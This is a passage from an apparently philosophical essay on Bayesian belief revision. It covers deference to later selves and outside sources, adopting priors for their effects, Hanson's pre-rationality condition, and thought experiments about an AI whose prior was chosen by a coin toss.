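where D is the amount by which the agent expects r to exceed the credence that true evidence would support. In Persi's case, r is 1 and D is 0.05. In the case of the drug, if the later confidence has no bearing on whether people can fly, D is 0.99 minus the present credence, so the present credence stays where it is.

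The corrected equation holds for every coherent agent, so it can't rule out any opinion about a source, but it is useful because it separates the source's number from the adjustment. Suppose Bob exaggerates. He still announces 0.9 a quarter of the time and 0.1 the rest of the time, but the agent puts the chance of rain at 0.36 when he says 0.9 and 0.28 when he says 0.1, so the corrections are 0.54 and −0.18. An agent that adopted Bob's numbers would have an expected loss of 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 2.8 = 3.1, slightly worse than not asking. An agent that made the corrections would leave the umbrella at home whatever Bob said, and expect to lose 3.

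One supposed exception remains after the repair. Luc Bovens described a scientist at a small-town university who has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. The scientist knows that most scientists in that position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, with good reason. Bovens's example suggests that the scientist should stand by the hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives. Briggs thinks the scientist should lower their credence now if they expect the later evidence to be true and not misleading. Briggs seems right, because the record of similar discoveries is already evidence about this one.

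Huttegger keeps the principle but reinterprets violations of it. On this view, an agent that violates the principle can't regard its expected change of belief as epistemically rational. Ulysses violates it because he correctly predicts that the Sirens' song will distort his judgement, and he has no reason to bring his present beliefs into line with his later ones. Briggs similarly calls this self-doubt and distinguishes it from incoherence. The betting argument against Ulysses shows that he expects to go wrong, but his present credences may be perfectly consistent.

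Huttegger also extends the accuracy argument for conditioning to later credences of any origin. If a later credence differs from the agent's present credence conditional on it, the agent expects the conditional credence to have a smaller squared error. The same calculation applies to Bob when he exaggerates. Copying his numbers gives an expected Brier score of 0.306, which is worse than the 0.21 the agent expects from ignoring him and keeping a credence of 0.3. Correcting his numbers gives 0.209, which is very slightly better.

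The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn adds a principle for the cases that the original one leaves out. If the diner will be worse informed later, the later self should defer to the earlier one. On finding a diary entry about the spaghetti, the diner should abandon 0.1 and adopt the credence they had at the table. Spohn combines the two principles into a single rule that an agent should defer to whichever position it considers superior. This works well when a change is entirely for the better or entirely for the worse. If the diner forgets some things and then learns others, neither position deserves full trust, and the diner would have to work out what they would have believed if they had learned without forgetting. In every case the agent uses its present opinions to decide which position is superior.

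### Conditioning on Bob's credence

An agent that moves its credence in rain from 0.3 to 0.9 because Bob's is 0.9 would reach the same credence by conditioning, so it need not replace its prior with his. Its prior already specified how Bob's credence was connected with rain, and learning that his credence is 0.9 only determines which conditional probability applies. Beforehand, the agent preferred to learn something before choosing, rather than to have a different prior.

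Bob may have the same ur-prior as the agent. Suppose he shares the agent's original table for rain and the morning sky, and differs only in having looked out of the window. His credence in rain is then 0.6 if the sky is dark and 0.1 if it is clear, as the agent's would be if it had looked. By deferring to him, the agent applies its own standards to evidence it hasn't seen.

Conditioning also gives better results than copying when the agent has evidence that Bob lacks, because copying ignores that evidence. Suppose Bob's charts lead him to give rain a probability of 0.1, and the agent then sees a dark sky, which, according to its table, is 3.5 times as likely when rain is coming as when it is not. If the charts and the sky are independent given the weather, the odds of rain go from 1:9 to 3.5:9, and the agent's credence in rain should be 0.28.

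A source with different evidential standards comes closer to offering a new prior. Briggs imagines an agnostic who is thinking of enrolling at William James University, where all the professors are voluntarists, who think the will has a legitimate role in belief. The agnostic expects to end up with credence 0.9 in God's existence. They can defer to their later self if they think the training would help them notice evidence they now overlook, but they shouldn't if they think it would spoil their judgement. The restricted principle requires an agent to be certain that their later self will apply their present conditional credences, so it doesn't support deference by someone who expects to judge the same evidence by new standards.

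That person might still trust the university's graduates more than themselves. But if they are certain that the training would give them a credence of 0.9, and they trust that result completely, they should already have that credence without enrolling, since they know what it would be.

### Programs the agent has not run

A source can also be a computation instead of a person, like the factoring program in *Reflective Bayesianism*.

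Suppose the agent knows that 8,051 is the product of two primes and has credence 0.25 that the smaller one ends in 3. Someone offers it a ticket that costs 0.50 and pays 1 if the smaller prime does end in 3. With a credence of 0.25, the agent declines. If it can first run a program that factors the number, it will buy the ticket only if the smaller prime turns out to end in 3. Its expected gain is then 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125, so it should run the program if doing so costs less than 0.125. The program returns 83 and 97, so the agent buys the ticket.

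The agent could treat the output as an observation and condition on it, as it does with Bob. But it can't learn from the output which possible world it is in, since 83 × 97 = 8,051 in all of them. An agent with unlimited computing power would have been certain of the answer from the start. According to *Reflective Bayesianism*, the view that nobody can gain information without observing something makes sense only for an agent like that. Other agents can learn by thinking, and can coherently want credences based on more thinking than they have done.

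In the discussion below the essay, Demski pointed to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them as the computation continues. A logical inductor comes to trust its own later probabilities without knowing what they will be. A commenter objected that it trusts them only as it would trust any other reliable program, without recognizing them as its own. Demski agreed that this was a philosophical problem but didn't think it had to be solved first. Whether the agent recognizes the later probabilities as its own makes no difference to its preference, because it prefers them for their reliability.

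These cases give an agent much more reason to think further than to adopt a new prior. The agent that factors 8,051 learns something that followed from the arithmetic it already accepted. It doesn't change any of its standards for evidence, such as how strongly a dark sky supports rain.

Fuchs and Schack describe a case that is harder to classify, in which a physicist measures the polarization of 4,000 photons, recording each result as 0 or 1. The physicist's prior treats the order of the results as irrelevant, and about half of them are 0s, so conditioning gives a probability of about one half for the next result. The physicist then notices that the sequence matches the first 4,000 binary digits of π, and becomes 99% confident that the next result will match the next digit. Fuchs and Schack argue that this change isn't incoherent, because the betting argument requires conditioning only if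 the physicist was certain beforehand what credence such a sequence would produce.

By the definition used so far, the physicist has revised their written prior. Before the experiment, they could also have preferred to bet according to whatever they would think after studying the data, rather than let a machine bet by conditioning the written prior on the data. But if asked at the outset, they would probably have agreed that the digits of π were a likelier pattern than most. In that case, the written prior was an incomplete record of their opinions, and noticing the pattern helped them complete it.

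### Sources too large to model

Demski has another reply to the claim that an agent can simply condition on what a better-informed source believes. Conditioning this way requires a prior probability for every set of credences the source might have. If the source's system of beliefs is at least as large as the agent's own, the agent may have no room to model all the states the source could be in. Huttegger's derivation of the reflection principle assumes that this problem doesn't arise, since it requires each possible world to specify the later credence and the agent to already be able to express every proposition about that credence.

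Suppose an agent with little memory has only a rough opinion that the national weather service predicts much better than the agent does. The agent could copy all of the service's probabilities, including those that determine how to respond to new data. Conditioning wouldn't produce this change, because the agent's prior doesn't assign probabilities to most of the systems the service might be using. The change is therefore a revision in the strict sense, and the agent can coherently prefer it, using its rough opinion to estimate the benefit. An agent with enough memory would get at least the same benefit by conditioning.

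Even the small agent can often ask about one thing at a time instead of replacing all its probabilities. To use the service's forecast for tomorrow, it has to model only one number, and it can also track how far to trust that number. Suppose the agent is 95% confident that the service is accurate and gives a 5% chance that the forecasts are unrelated to the weather, in which case rain has a probability of 0.3 every day. The service then forecasts a 90% chance of rain on each of three days, and all three are dry. Three dry days have a probability of 0.001 if the service is accurate and 0.343 if its forecasts are unrelated to the weather, so the agent's confidence in the service falls from 95% to about 5%. If the agent had replaced its own probabilities with the service's, its only estimate of the service's reliability would be the service's own.

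## When holding a belief changes what happens

The two-line proof that no prior q beats the current prior p assumes that holding q affects outcomes only through the acts it leads to. If holding q has other effects, their expected utility under p may be high enough that the agent wants to adopt q.

### Less accurate now, more accurate later

Ye gives an example in which the agent cares only about accuracy. The agent's prior gives each of two possible worlds a probability of 1/2. God offers to tell the agent which world is actual if it first changes its prior to 1/3 for the first world and 2/3 for the second. If it refuses, it will learn nothing. Ye scores the agent's credences in two successive periods with the Brier score, adding the squared errors for both worlds and negating the sum so that higher is better.

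| | first period | second period | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep (1/2, 1/2) | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| move to (1/3, 2/3) | −5/9 | 0 | −5/9 |

An agent that keeps its prior is off by 1/2 on each world, so it scores −(1/4 + 1/4) = −1/2 in each period. An agent that switches to the new prior scores −8/9 in the first period if the first world is actual and −2/9 if the second is. The old prior gives the two worlds equal probability, so the expected score is −5/9. In the second period the agent that switched knows the truth and scores 0. Judged by the old prior, switching therefore lowers the expected score by 1/18 in the first period but raises it by 1/2 in the second.

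Ye compares this to a diner who will visit a restaurant twice. The salad is worth 1, and the soup is worth either 5 or −5, with equal probability. Ordering salad both times is worth 2. Ordering soup today and then choosing the better dish next week is worth 0.5 × (5 + 5) + 0.5 × (−5 + 1) = 3. The comparison is imperfect because the diner learns about the soup by tasting it, whereas an agent learns nothing by changing its prior unless something responds to the change.

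Outside the example, nobody guarantees a response, but Ye suggests two ways a new prior could make one more likely. People are better at spotting flaws in reasoning that goes against their beliefs, so an agent that has abandoned its old prior may notice mistakes in it. And a scientist who is confident in a theory may run experiments in the hope of confirming it, which a neutral scientist may not bother to do. Neither effect helps an agent that will die soon, that already has most of the relevant evidence, or that will receive the same evidence whatever it believes.

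Suppose moving to (1/3, 2/3) gives the agent only a probability r of learning the truth. If it can return to its old prior whenever it learns nothing, it should move if r is above 1/9. If it must keep the new prior for the second period, r has to be above 1/5.

An evidentialist, who thinks that credences should fit the evidence, will object that this agent knowingly adopts a credence its evidence doesn't support. Ye replies that the argument is for people who judge a change of prior by its expected accuracy. That reply is enough for a Bayesian agent that already chooses acts by their expected consequences. Ye adds that such changes fit a "dynamic" evidentialism, on which an inquirer departs from the evidence less and less often as there is less left to learn. This is unlikely to satisfy an evidentialist, who has as much reason to object to the first departure as to the last.

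### A jump that depends on confidence

Suppose a jumper's chance of clearing a ditch is 0.4 + 0.5x, where x is the jumper's credence in success. The credence matches the chance it produces only when x = 0.8, but certainty would raise the chance to 0.9. If clearing the ditch has a utility of 10, failing has a utility of 0, and the credence affects nothing else, then a credence of 0.8 gives an expected utility of 8 and a credence of 1 gives 9, so the jumper has a reason to become certain.

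Certainty overstates the chance, and yet the jumper can expect to be closer to the truth by holding it. Someone who holds x expects a squared error of

(0.4 + 0.5x)(1 − x)² + (0.6 − 0.5x)x² = 0.4 − 0.3x,

which is lowest at x = 1. The last column below shows what happens if we instead fix the chance of success at 0.8 and ask how far each number would be from the truth.

| credence | chance if the jumper holds it | expected error from holding it | expected error at a fixed chance of 0.8 |
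|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, distinguishes these two ratings. We can rate a credence function q as a mathematical object, or we can rate someone's having it. With U for accuracy, the two ratings are

Σ p(w) · U(q, w) for the function, and

Σ p(w given that the agent holds q) · U(q, w) for having it.

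Strict propriety guarantees only that an agent with credences p expects p to score best when the effects of adopting a credence are ignored. Including those effects makes no difference when the agent's beliefs don't affect the facts they are about, as with a belief about rain when deciding whether to take an umbrella.

In Carr's own example, a yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do it. Every credence then matches its chance, but only 0 and 1 guarantee perfect accuracy, so judging a credence by how accurate you would be if you held it rules out 0.5. Carr thinks 0.5 can be perfectly rational, because the teacher's information is symmetrical between success and failure, and it would be odd if it supported certainty of either but nothing in between. But in a similar case, only the extreme credences seem permissible to the philosopher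 Hilary Greaves.

Carr concludes that rational belief doesn't aim at accuracy, if that means choosing whichever beliefs will turn out most accurate. That leaves it unclear why anyone should care about the first rating, which measures how accurate a credence would be even in worlds where nobody holds it. The jumper can decide without answering this question. Becoming certain is an act that affects the jump, so the decision depends on the second rating.

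### Emily and the children

Greaves's paper *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013) contains a more troubling case. Emily sees a child playing on the grass. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with chance 1 − 0.5x, where x is her credence that the first child is there. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten has a 0.5 chance of coming out. With credence 0.5 for each of them, her squared errors over the eleven children add up to 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she can persuade herself that the first child isn't there, all ten will come out. She can be certain that they will, so her total squared error is 1, all of it from her false belief about the first child.

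Greaves thinks that our ordinary notion of rationality forbids this trade and that theories based on accuracy alone can't explain why. Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, reply that she has counted too few propositions. After the trade, Emily is certain of a complete but false description of the garden. She is therefore completely wrong about half of all the propositions that describe the children, including "the first child is here if and only if the second comes out". Over all these propositions, her average squared error is 0.5, compared with about 0.25 if she believes what she sees.

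This removes Greaves's example but not the general problem. Joyce and Weatherson expect that agents can often improve their accuracy by going against their evidence, especially where a credence affects whether the proposition it is about is true. The jump is such a case. It raises a single yes-or-no question, so there are no neglected propositions to reverse the result.

In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein distinguish acts from states. They use Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a detective who follows a shopper and writes down what he buys. If the shopper has butter on his list but buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. Acts are good if they make the world fit our desires, and beliefs are good if they fit the world. Adopting the false belief may be the act that best gets Emily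 the accuracy she wants, but it would be irrational for her to be in the resulting state. In that state, she would know that a credence function giving 1 to all eleven children was more accurate than her own, even though adopting it would make the presence of some of the children a matter of chance again.

This seems the right way to treat Emily. It also lets us say both that becoming certain of success is the better act for the jumper and that this certainty is inaccurate, since the jump fails one time in ten.

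### Optimism and its price

A belief can also have value because it is pleasant. The economists Brunnermeier and Parker, in *Optimal Expectations*, ask which prior makes people best off if they enjoy looking forward to good outcomes. In their two-period version, a person invests in the first period and spends the proceeds in the second. The prior determines how much the person enjoys the prospect, but also how they invest. The best prior maximizes

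W = ½ Ê[u] + ½ E[u],

where Ê is the expectation by the person's own prior and E is the expectation by the objective probabilities.

Suppose an investor with logarithmic utility and wealth of 1 can stake any share of that wealth on an asset. The asset doubles the stake with probability 0.6 and loses it with probability 0.4. If the investor's credence that the stake will double is x, and x is at least 0.5, the investor will stake a share of 2x − 1.

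| credence | share staked | anticipated utility | objective expected utility | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.70 | 40% | 0.082 | −0.002 | 0.040 |
| 0.82 | 64% | 0.222 | −0.112 | 0.055 |
| 0.90 | 80% | 0.368 | −0.291 | 0.038 |

The best credence is about 0.82. Moving from the accurate credence of 0.60 to 0.61 adds 0.0043 to anticipated utility and reduces what the investor can expect to receive by only 0.0002. As in the insurance example, the loss from a small error grows with its square, while the pleasure grows in proportion to the error. Beyond about 0.82, the added loss from bad investments exceeds the added pleasure from optimism.

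There may be more than one best prior. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's markets, investors who start out identical split into two groups. Neither group holds the accurate prior, but both are equally well off with the priors they have. About 78% of investors overestimate the asset's prospects and buy it, while the other 22% underestimate them and bet on a fall.

An agent whose current prior matches the objective probabilities could do this calculation and prefer to be more optimistic. But Brunnermeier and Parker don't assume anyone does this. They treat the bias as hard-wired and subconscious, and their investors can't work out the true probabilities from the model and their own beliefs. The model therefore supports the claim that an agent would be better off with q, but it doesn't show whether an agent that chose q for this reason could keep it.

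### Would pretending do as well?

If an agent can get the same benefit by acting as though it believed q, it has no need to adopt q. God can presumably tell the difference, so pretending won't work in Ye's example, but it often might in real inquiries. An agent that wants to find flaws in its reasoning can show that reasoning to someone who disagrees. And an agent that reliably acts on p would already run any experiment that is worth running according to p, whether or not it expected to confirm anything. It needs extra confidence only if it can't get itself to act on p.

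Ye holds that even if the argument applies only to agents who are less than ideally rational, it is still worth asking what is second best for them. Citing Aronowitz, Ye adds that an inquirer must sometimes really hold a belief to be motivated by it. The same may be true of the jumper. Running up as if confident will help if the problem is a timid run-up, but not if doubt itself spoils the take-off. An investor who only pretends to expect a fortune presumably gets little pleasure from the pretence.

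Sometimes the agent would do best to hold q while acting on p. Suppose bringing a safety rope reduces the jumper's payoff by 1, and falling without it reduces the payoff by 30. With credence 0.8, the jumper brings the rope and expects 8 − 1 = 7. With credence 1, the jumper leaves the rope behind as useless, and the expected payoff, as judged by p, is only 9 − 3 = 6. Becoming certain is now a mistake unless the jumper ties on the rope first, which raises the expected payoff to 9 − 1 = 8.

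The investor could use the same method. Brunnermeier and Parker assume that nobody can enjoy optimistic beliefs while making decisions with accurate ones, but a binding commitment would let the investor decide with accurate beliefs first and enjoy optimistic ones afterwards. If the investor locked in a stake of 20% and then became certain of the good result, the average would be 0.101, almost twice the best figure in the table.

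### Will the agent want to go back?

Once the agent has adopted q, it uses q to judge whether to return to p. If God broke the promise in Ye's example, the agent at (1/3, 2/3) would expect to lose 1/18 in each period by going back to (1/2, 1/2), the same amount it had expected to lose in the first period by leaving. An agent that wants its old prior back should therefore arrange the return while it still holds p, for example by asking someone else to reverse the change. With that arrangement, the move becomes worthwhile at a 1/9 chance of learning the truth, rather than 1/5.

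If God keeps the promise, no arrangement is needed, because the agent reaches the same certainty from either prior after conditioning on the truth. The outcome of the jump would similarly correct the jumper's credence, unless the jumper had credence 1 in success and then fell. The jumper would then have to condition on an event with probability zero, which the rule doesn't allow. A credence of 0.99 avoids this and lowers the chance of success only from 0.9 to 0.895.

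Some useful credences are hard to keep for long enough. A jumper who knows the formula and notices their own certainty can work out that the chance of success is only 0.9. Adopting 0.9 lowers the chance to 0.85, adopting that lowers it to 0.825, and so on down to 0.8. *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes* raises a similar difficulty for Emily, supposing she could press a button that made her believe she had taken a drug that causes hallucinations of children. If she remembered pressing it, she could hardly go on believing she had taken the drug, so the button might also have to make her forget. By contrast, someone who uses a device to copy an expert's beliefs about fish has a reason to trust those beliefs when they remember where they came from. Brunnermeier and Parker also note that people who knew how their priors had been chosen might question them.

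In another of Carr's examples, you have no coherent credence to settle on. You will manage a handstand if and only if your credence that you will is at most 0.5. If you hold 0.5 and know it, you can infer that you will succeed, but raising your credence makes you fail. The most accurate credences you can have are 0.5 in success and 0 in failure, which don't add up to 1.

An agent with prior p can coherently prefer to adopt q if it can keep q for long enough. The two-line proof doesn't forbid this, because the agent can't get the benefits of holding q just by choosing the acts that are best under q. Adopting q is a further act, and the agent prefers it under p because of its effects. But judging by p, the agent doesn't accept q as a description of the world. In Ye's example, an agent with p expects q to be less accurate than p in the first period, and if God offered to reveal the truth unconditionally,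 the agent would keep p and expect a total of −1/2 instead of −5/9.

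## Learning where one's prior came from

An agent may learn what gave it its prior, whether genes, upbringing or a programmer. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, borrows an example from William Talbott. Suppose you are convinced that fleas sing, and you learn that your conviction comes from an experiment in which researchers physically altered people's brains to give them odd beliefs. It seems irrational to keep the belief. Hanson suggests that it might also be irrational to be more optimistic than your sister just because of a random draw of genes.

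Conditioning doesn't guarantee this result. If the experiment is irrelevant under your prior to whether fleas sing, learning about the experiment doesn't change your credence that they do. Hanson therefore proposes a constraint on priors that goes beyond the rules of probability.

### Pre-priors

Economists usually model a group of Bayesian agents with a set of states, a prior for each agent and a description of what each agent knows in each state. No agent's prior varies from state to state, so nobody in the model can be uncertain about anyone's prior. The model therefore can't express a thought like "I had an even chance of inheriting my mother's optimism". Hanson extends it in three steps:

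1. A pre-state is an ordinary state paired with a list (p₁, …, pₙ) of the priors that the n agents receive.
2. Each agent i has a pre-prior qᵢ, a probability distribution over pre-states. It represents what the agent would think if it didn't yet know which priors anyone had received. Different agents may have different pre-priors.
3. The agent's prior must agree with its pre-prior. For every ordinary event E,

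qᵢ(E given p₁, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E).

Hanson calls this the pre-rationality condition. An agent that meets it has the credences it would have reached by conditioning its pre-prior on who received which prior. People learn about genetics during their lives, so Hanson also gives a version that conditions both sets of credences on background information such as Mendel's laws.

Hanson's main example is a pair of astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is open and infinite or closed and finite. Call them Ada and Ben, and suppose each could have received a prior of 0.7 or 0.3 in an open universe. Ada actually received 0.7 and Ben 0.3. To meet the condition, Ada's pre-prior must give an open universe these probabilities:

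| | Ben receives 0.7 | Ben receives 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ada receives 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ada receives 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The right-hand side of the condition contains only Ada's prior, so the probability depends on her prior and not on Ben's. Ada must therefore believe that she would have received 0.3 only in situations where an open universe was less likely. She must also believe that Ben's prior is evidence about the universe only because it is evidence about her own. For example, suppose each of them was equally likely to receive 0.7 or 0.3, with an 80% chance that their priors would match. Learning only that Ben received 0.7 would then raise the probability of an open universe from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If Ada already knew her own prior, learning Ben's would not change the probability.

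Ben's pre-prior has to meet the same condition, so he must believe that his own prior tracks the truth and that Ada's does so only through his. The astronomers therefore disagree about where their priors came from as well as about the universe. Hanson's later essay *Rationality Requires Common Priors* summarizes what each must believe as "my prior had special origins".

Ordinary theories of inheritance don't support Ada's belief. Mendel's rules treat siblings symmetrically, and genes for optimism don't become more common in an infinite universe. If Ada accepts that an open universe is equally likely whether she and Ben have their actual priors or each other's, the condition requires 0.7 to equal 0.3. Agents who agree that their priors could just as easily have been swapped must therefore have the same prior. Hanson thinks the same holds for priors that children copy from adults, since nothing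 suggests that some children are much better at copying the parts that correlate with the truth.

### Common priors and disagreement

Hanson's result bears on an old dispute about whether rational people must share a prior. Most models in economics assume that they do. The economist Robert Aumann defended the assumption on the ground that people's probabilities should differ only when their information does. In 1976 he proved that if two people have the same prior, and their credences in some proposition are common knowledge, those credences are equal. (Common knowledge means that both know the credences, both know that both know them, and so on.)

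People often disagree in ways that seem impossible for Bayesians who share a prior. Hanson's essay describes someone who tells a colleague, "I expect your estimate to be too high", and still expects it to be too high after the colleague has taken the warning into account. Two Bayesians with a common prior couldn't be in this position, so either people who disagree like this are irrational or their priors differ.

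Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists treat utilities as personal but not probabilities, when Savage's theory derives both separately for each person. Morris also argues that an assumption ruling out public disagreement between apparently rational people will fail to explain much of the world. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, replies that Aumann's proof needs more than a common prior. For example, it must be common knowledge which prior the agents share and that they all condition on their evidence. Lederman describes cases in which people share a prior, update correctly on true evidence and still knowingly disagree because one of these assumptions fails.

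Other critics doubt that the assumption means anything definite. Gul argues in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* that, on one interpretation of Aumann's model, the stage at which agents have only their priors is meaningless. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, considers Aumann's defence purely formal. Hanson's pre-priors are open to a similar complaint, since they describe an even earlier stage that nobody has been through. But Hanson's argument requires only that each agent's beliefs about the world fit its beliefs about where they came from. It doesn't assume that rational people share a prior, or even a pre-prior.

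Morris's question about utilities also leads to an objection to Hanson. In *Reflections on Prerationality*, Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, points out that if agents should treat their priors as news about how they were made, they should apparently treat their utility functions the same way. People who agreed about the origins of their desires would then have to want the same things, which Dai considers absurd. Hanson replied that beliefs are about the world and values are about the agent, so values can reasonably change when the agent changes and the world doesn't.

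Hanson's reply requires there to be a fact about which of an agent's dispositions are beliefs and which are values. The agent's choices alone don't determine this, as Hanson acknowledges, so someone who observed only those choices couldn't tell whether the agent was pre-rational.

### An AI whose prior depends on a coin

Dai tested the condition on a case simple enough to calculate. A programmer tosses coin B to choose an AI's prior about coin A, which someone will toss later. If B lands heads, the AI gets a prior of 0.6 that A will land heads, and if B lands tails, it gets 0.4. B lands heads, so the AI starts with 0.6, and the programmer then tells it how that number was chosen.

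To be pre-rational, the AI needs a pre-prior q with

q(A lands heads given that the AI gets 0.6) = 0.6, and

q(A lands heads given that the AI gets 0.4) = 0.4.

Coin B determines which prior the AI gets. If the coins are independent, both left-hand sides equal q(A lands heads), which can't be both 0.6 and 0.4, so no pre-prior satisfies the condition. A pre-prior on which the coins match 60% of the time would satisfy it, but the programmer insists that they are unconnected. The programmer could have avoided the problem by not tossing a coin for the prior. But as Dai notes, we can't avoid it ourselves, because our priors evolved partly through the shuffling of genes.

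Hanson suggested in reply that an agent with a reasonable pre-prior should change its prior to the one the condition requires. Dai answered that this would leave the AI's prior unchanged. The AI thinks coin A has a 0.6 chance of landing heads, so its natural pre-prior assigns heads 0.6 however coin B lands. Conditioning that pre-prior on "I got 0.6" yields 0.6. The condition fails only for the case in which the AI would have got 0.4, and the AI concludes that its counterpart in that case would have been mistaken.

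Hanson's repair would move the AI to 0.5 if its pre-prior gave heads a probability of 0.5. But the AI has no source for that number. We supply it when we hear the story because we know about coins.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an example in which it seems right for an AI to dismiss the views of an AI that could have been built instead. Suppose the prize in a lottery with three-digit tickets is a kit for building an AI. Riana wins and builds an AI that gives any ticket a 1/1,000 chance of winning. If Sally had won, she would have built one that gave her next ticket a 1/10 chance, because she believes that tickets in her hand are lucky. Riana's AI can accept that Sally would have built a different AI and still consider that AI irrational.

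Hanson agreed that someone who reasonably thinks "a crazy programmer would have given me crazy beliefs" isn't pre-rational by his definition. He said his main aim was to show that people who are not crazy, and who commonly believe this about each other, can't agree to disagree. This is a large concession if pre-rationality is meant to be a requirement on every rational agent, because Riana's AI violates the condition and seems to have nothing to correct. The condition treats her AI the same as Dai's, even though hers can defend 1/1,000 by counting the possible tickets and Dai's has no reason for 0.6 except that it was given that number.

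### What could make the AI change its mind

Demski, in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, observes that Dai's AI violates no law of probability or expected utility and has no motive to correct its prior. Demski still shares Hanson's sense that something is wrong with an AI that recognizes that an arbitrary process produced its prior but keeps the prior anyway, but doesn't know how to turn that sense into a rule. Part of the difficulty is that it's unclear what a pre-prior is. If theorists attribute a pre-prior to an agent that doesn't have it, the agent has no clear reason to care whether its prior fits. If the pre-prior represents the agent's own beliefs about what would have been true had its prior been different, it depends on counterfactual reasoning that nobody has properly formalized.

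Demski also describes a robot that could do what Hanson wants. Cosmic rays occasionally overwrite some of its stored beliefs, and its designers give it probabilities that let it repair itself when it finds evidence of damage. Suppose a memory cell stores a 0.6 chance of heads for coin A, but the rest of the robot's memory implies that 0.5 is normal for a coin. When the robot learns that a ray hit the cell, it stops trusting the 0.6 and returns to 0.5. This is ordinary conditioning, because the robot's prior already specified how far to trust each cell.

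The same explanation fits an example in Hanson's essay, in which you learn that someone put a probe in your brain a few minutes ago and randomly changed your prior. You would probably want to reverse the change. You can coherently want this if you still regard your earlier self as the better judge, just as an agent can defer to any trusted source. Dai's AI has no earlier opinion to return to and no undamaged memory with information about coin A.

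Hanson would have people move towards the average attitude of their species once they learn that genes explain why their own attitude differs from it. In the discussion below Demski's essay, a commenter asked why that would help. In the commenter's example, everyone rolls a die at birth for each of many propositions and takes a tenth of the result as their prior, so the average prior is 0.35. That average seems as worthless as any particular roll. Another participant replied that averaging removes the random variation without adding bias. The variance of the priors is about 0.029, so if everyone moved to 0.35, their average squared error would fall by 0.029, whichever propositions were true.

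But someone who rolled a six, and calculates with the resulting probability of 0.6, finds that moving to 0.35 would raise their expected squared error by 0.0625. To see the benefit, they would have to average over rolls that they know they didn't get.

### A trade between two possible AIs

Dai adapted Nesov's idea about trading across possible worlds to consider whether the AI could be influenced by the coin toss outcome that didn't happen. The AI that got 0.6 and the one that would have got 0.4 can't communicate, because only one of them exists. But their situations are symmetrical, so each can infer that if it moved to 0.5, the other would do the same. Neither can infer this about any other number, since reasoning that took one of them from 0.6 to 0.55 would presumably take the other from 0.4 to 0.45.

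Suppose the AI will use its credence to decide whether to buy insurance against heads at an unknown price, so that acting on x adds (x − p)²/2 to its expected loss, judged by p. The AI with 0.6 calculates these added losses:

| | both keep their priors | both move to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| coin B gave the AI 0.6 | 0 | 0.005 |
| coin B gave the AI 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| average | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Moving to 0.5 costs the AI 0.005 and saves its counterpart 0.015. If the AI counts both possible outcomes equally, it gains 0.005 on average. The AI with 0.4 would calculate the same gain, and so would anyone else, because for any credence c in heads,

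((0.6 − c)² + (0.4 − c)²)/4 − (0.5 − c)²/2 = 0.005.

Before coin B lands, then, everyone should agree that giving the AI a prior of 0.5 is better than tossing coin B to choose between 0.6 and 0.4, whatever they think about coin A. So we can fault the programmer's method without assuming that coin A is fair.

An AI that counts only its actual outcome will still refuse the trade. It knows that coin B landed heads, so it assigns zero probability to the case in which it got 0.4. Its counterpart in that case will never face an insurance decision, so the AI counts its own loss of 0.005 but not the 0.015 the counterpart would have saved. The trade is worthwhile only if the AI gives the counterpart's outcome a weight of more than one quarter. An updateless agent, which follows the policy with the highest expected value under its original prior, would give it one half.

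An AI that accepted the trade could buy insurance as if the chance of heads were 0.5 while still believing it was 0.6. Dai notes that an updateless agent makes such arrangements by choosing a policy, without changing its prior, but is unsure whether this is enough or whether the AI should really adopt 0.5. The trade itself gives the AI no reason to adopt 0.5, because the AI calculates the trade's benefits using 0.6.

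### Evidence that one reasons badly

Dai's AI learned that a coin had set its prior, but it had no reason to think it was applying that prior badly. People sometimes learn something that also calls their reasoning into question. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) discusses accusations such as "you just believe that because you are a liberal", which can be disturbing even when they don't address any of one's arguments.

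Schoenfield's (2025) *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* examines such challenges through the case of a cargo pilot who is asked in mid-flight to go to Los Angeles. The pilot has credence 0.5 that there is enough fuel. The gauges then provide evidence E, and the pilot knows that E strongly supports either "enough" or "not enough". After some thought, the pilot becomes confident that there is enough. Ground control then reports that the pilot has been suffering from hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. People with hypoxia do no better than chance at evaluating such evidence, and they don't notice that they are impaired. Philosophers including David Christensen and Vavova think the pilot should go back to about 0.5. Roger White, Michael Titelbaum and others reject verdicts of this kind.

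Conditioning seems to support White and Titelbaum. Suppose E really does support "enough fuel", so that before take-off the pilot's credence in it given E was 0.9. The pilot's brain has no effect on the fuel, so the credence given E *and* hypoxia was also 0.9. Judged by that prior, the possible responses to E have these expected squared errors:

| response to E | expected squared error |
|---|---|
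| adopt 0.9, the credence that E supports | 0.09 |
| return to 0.5 | 0.25 |
| adopt 0.9 or 0.1 at random, as hypoxia would cause | 0.41 |

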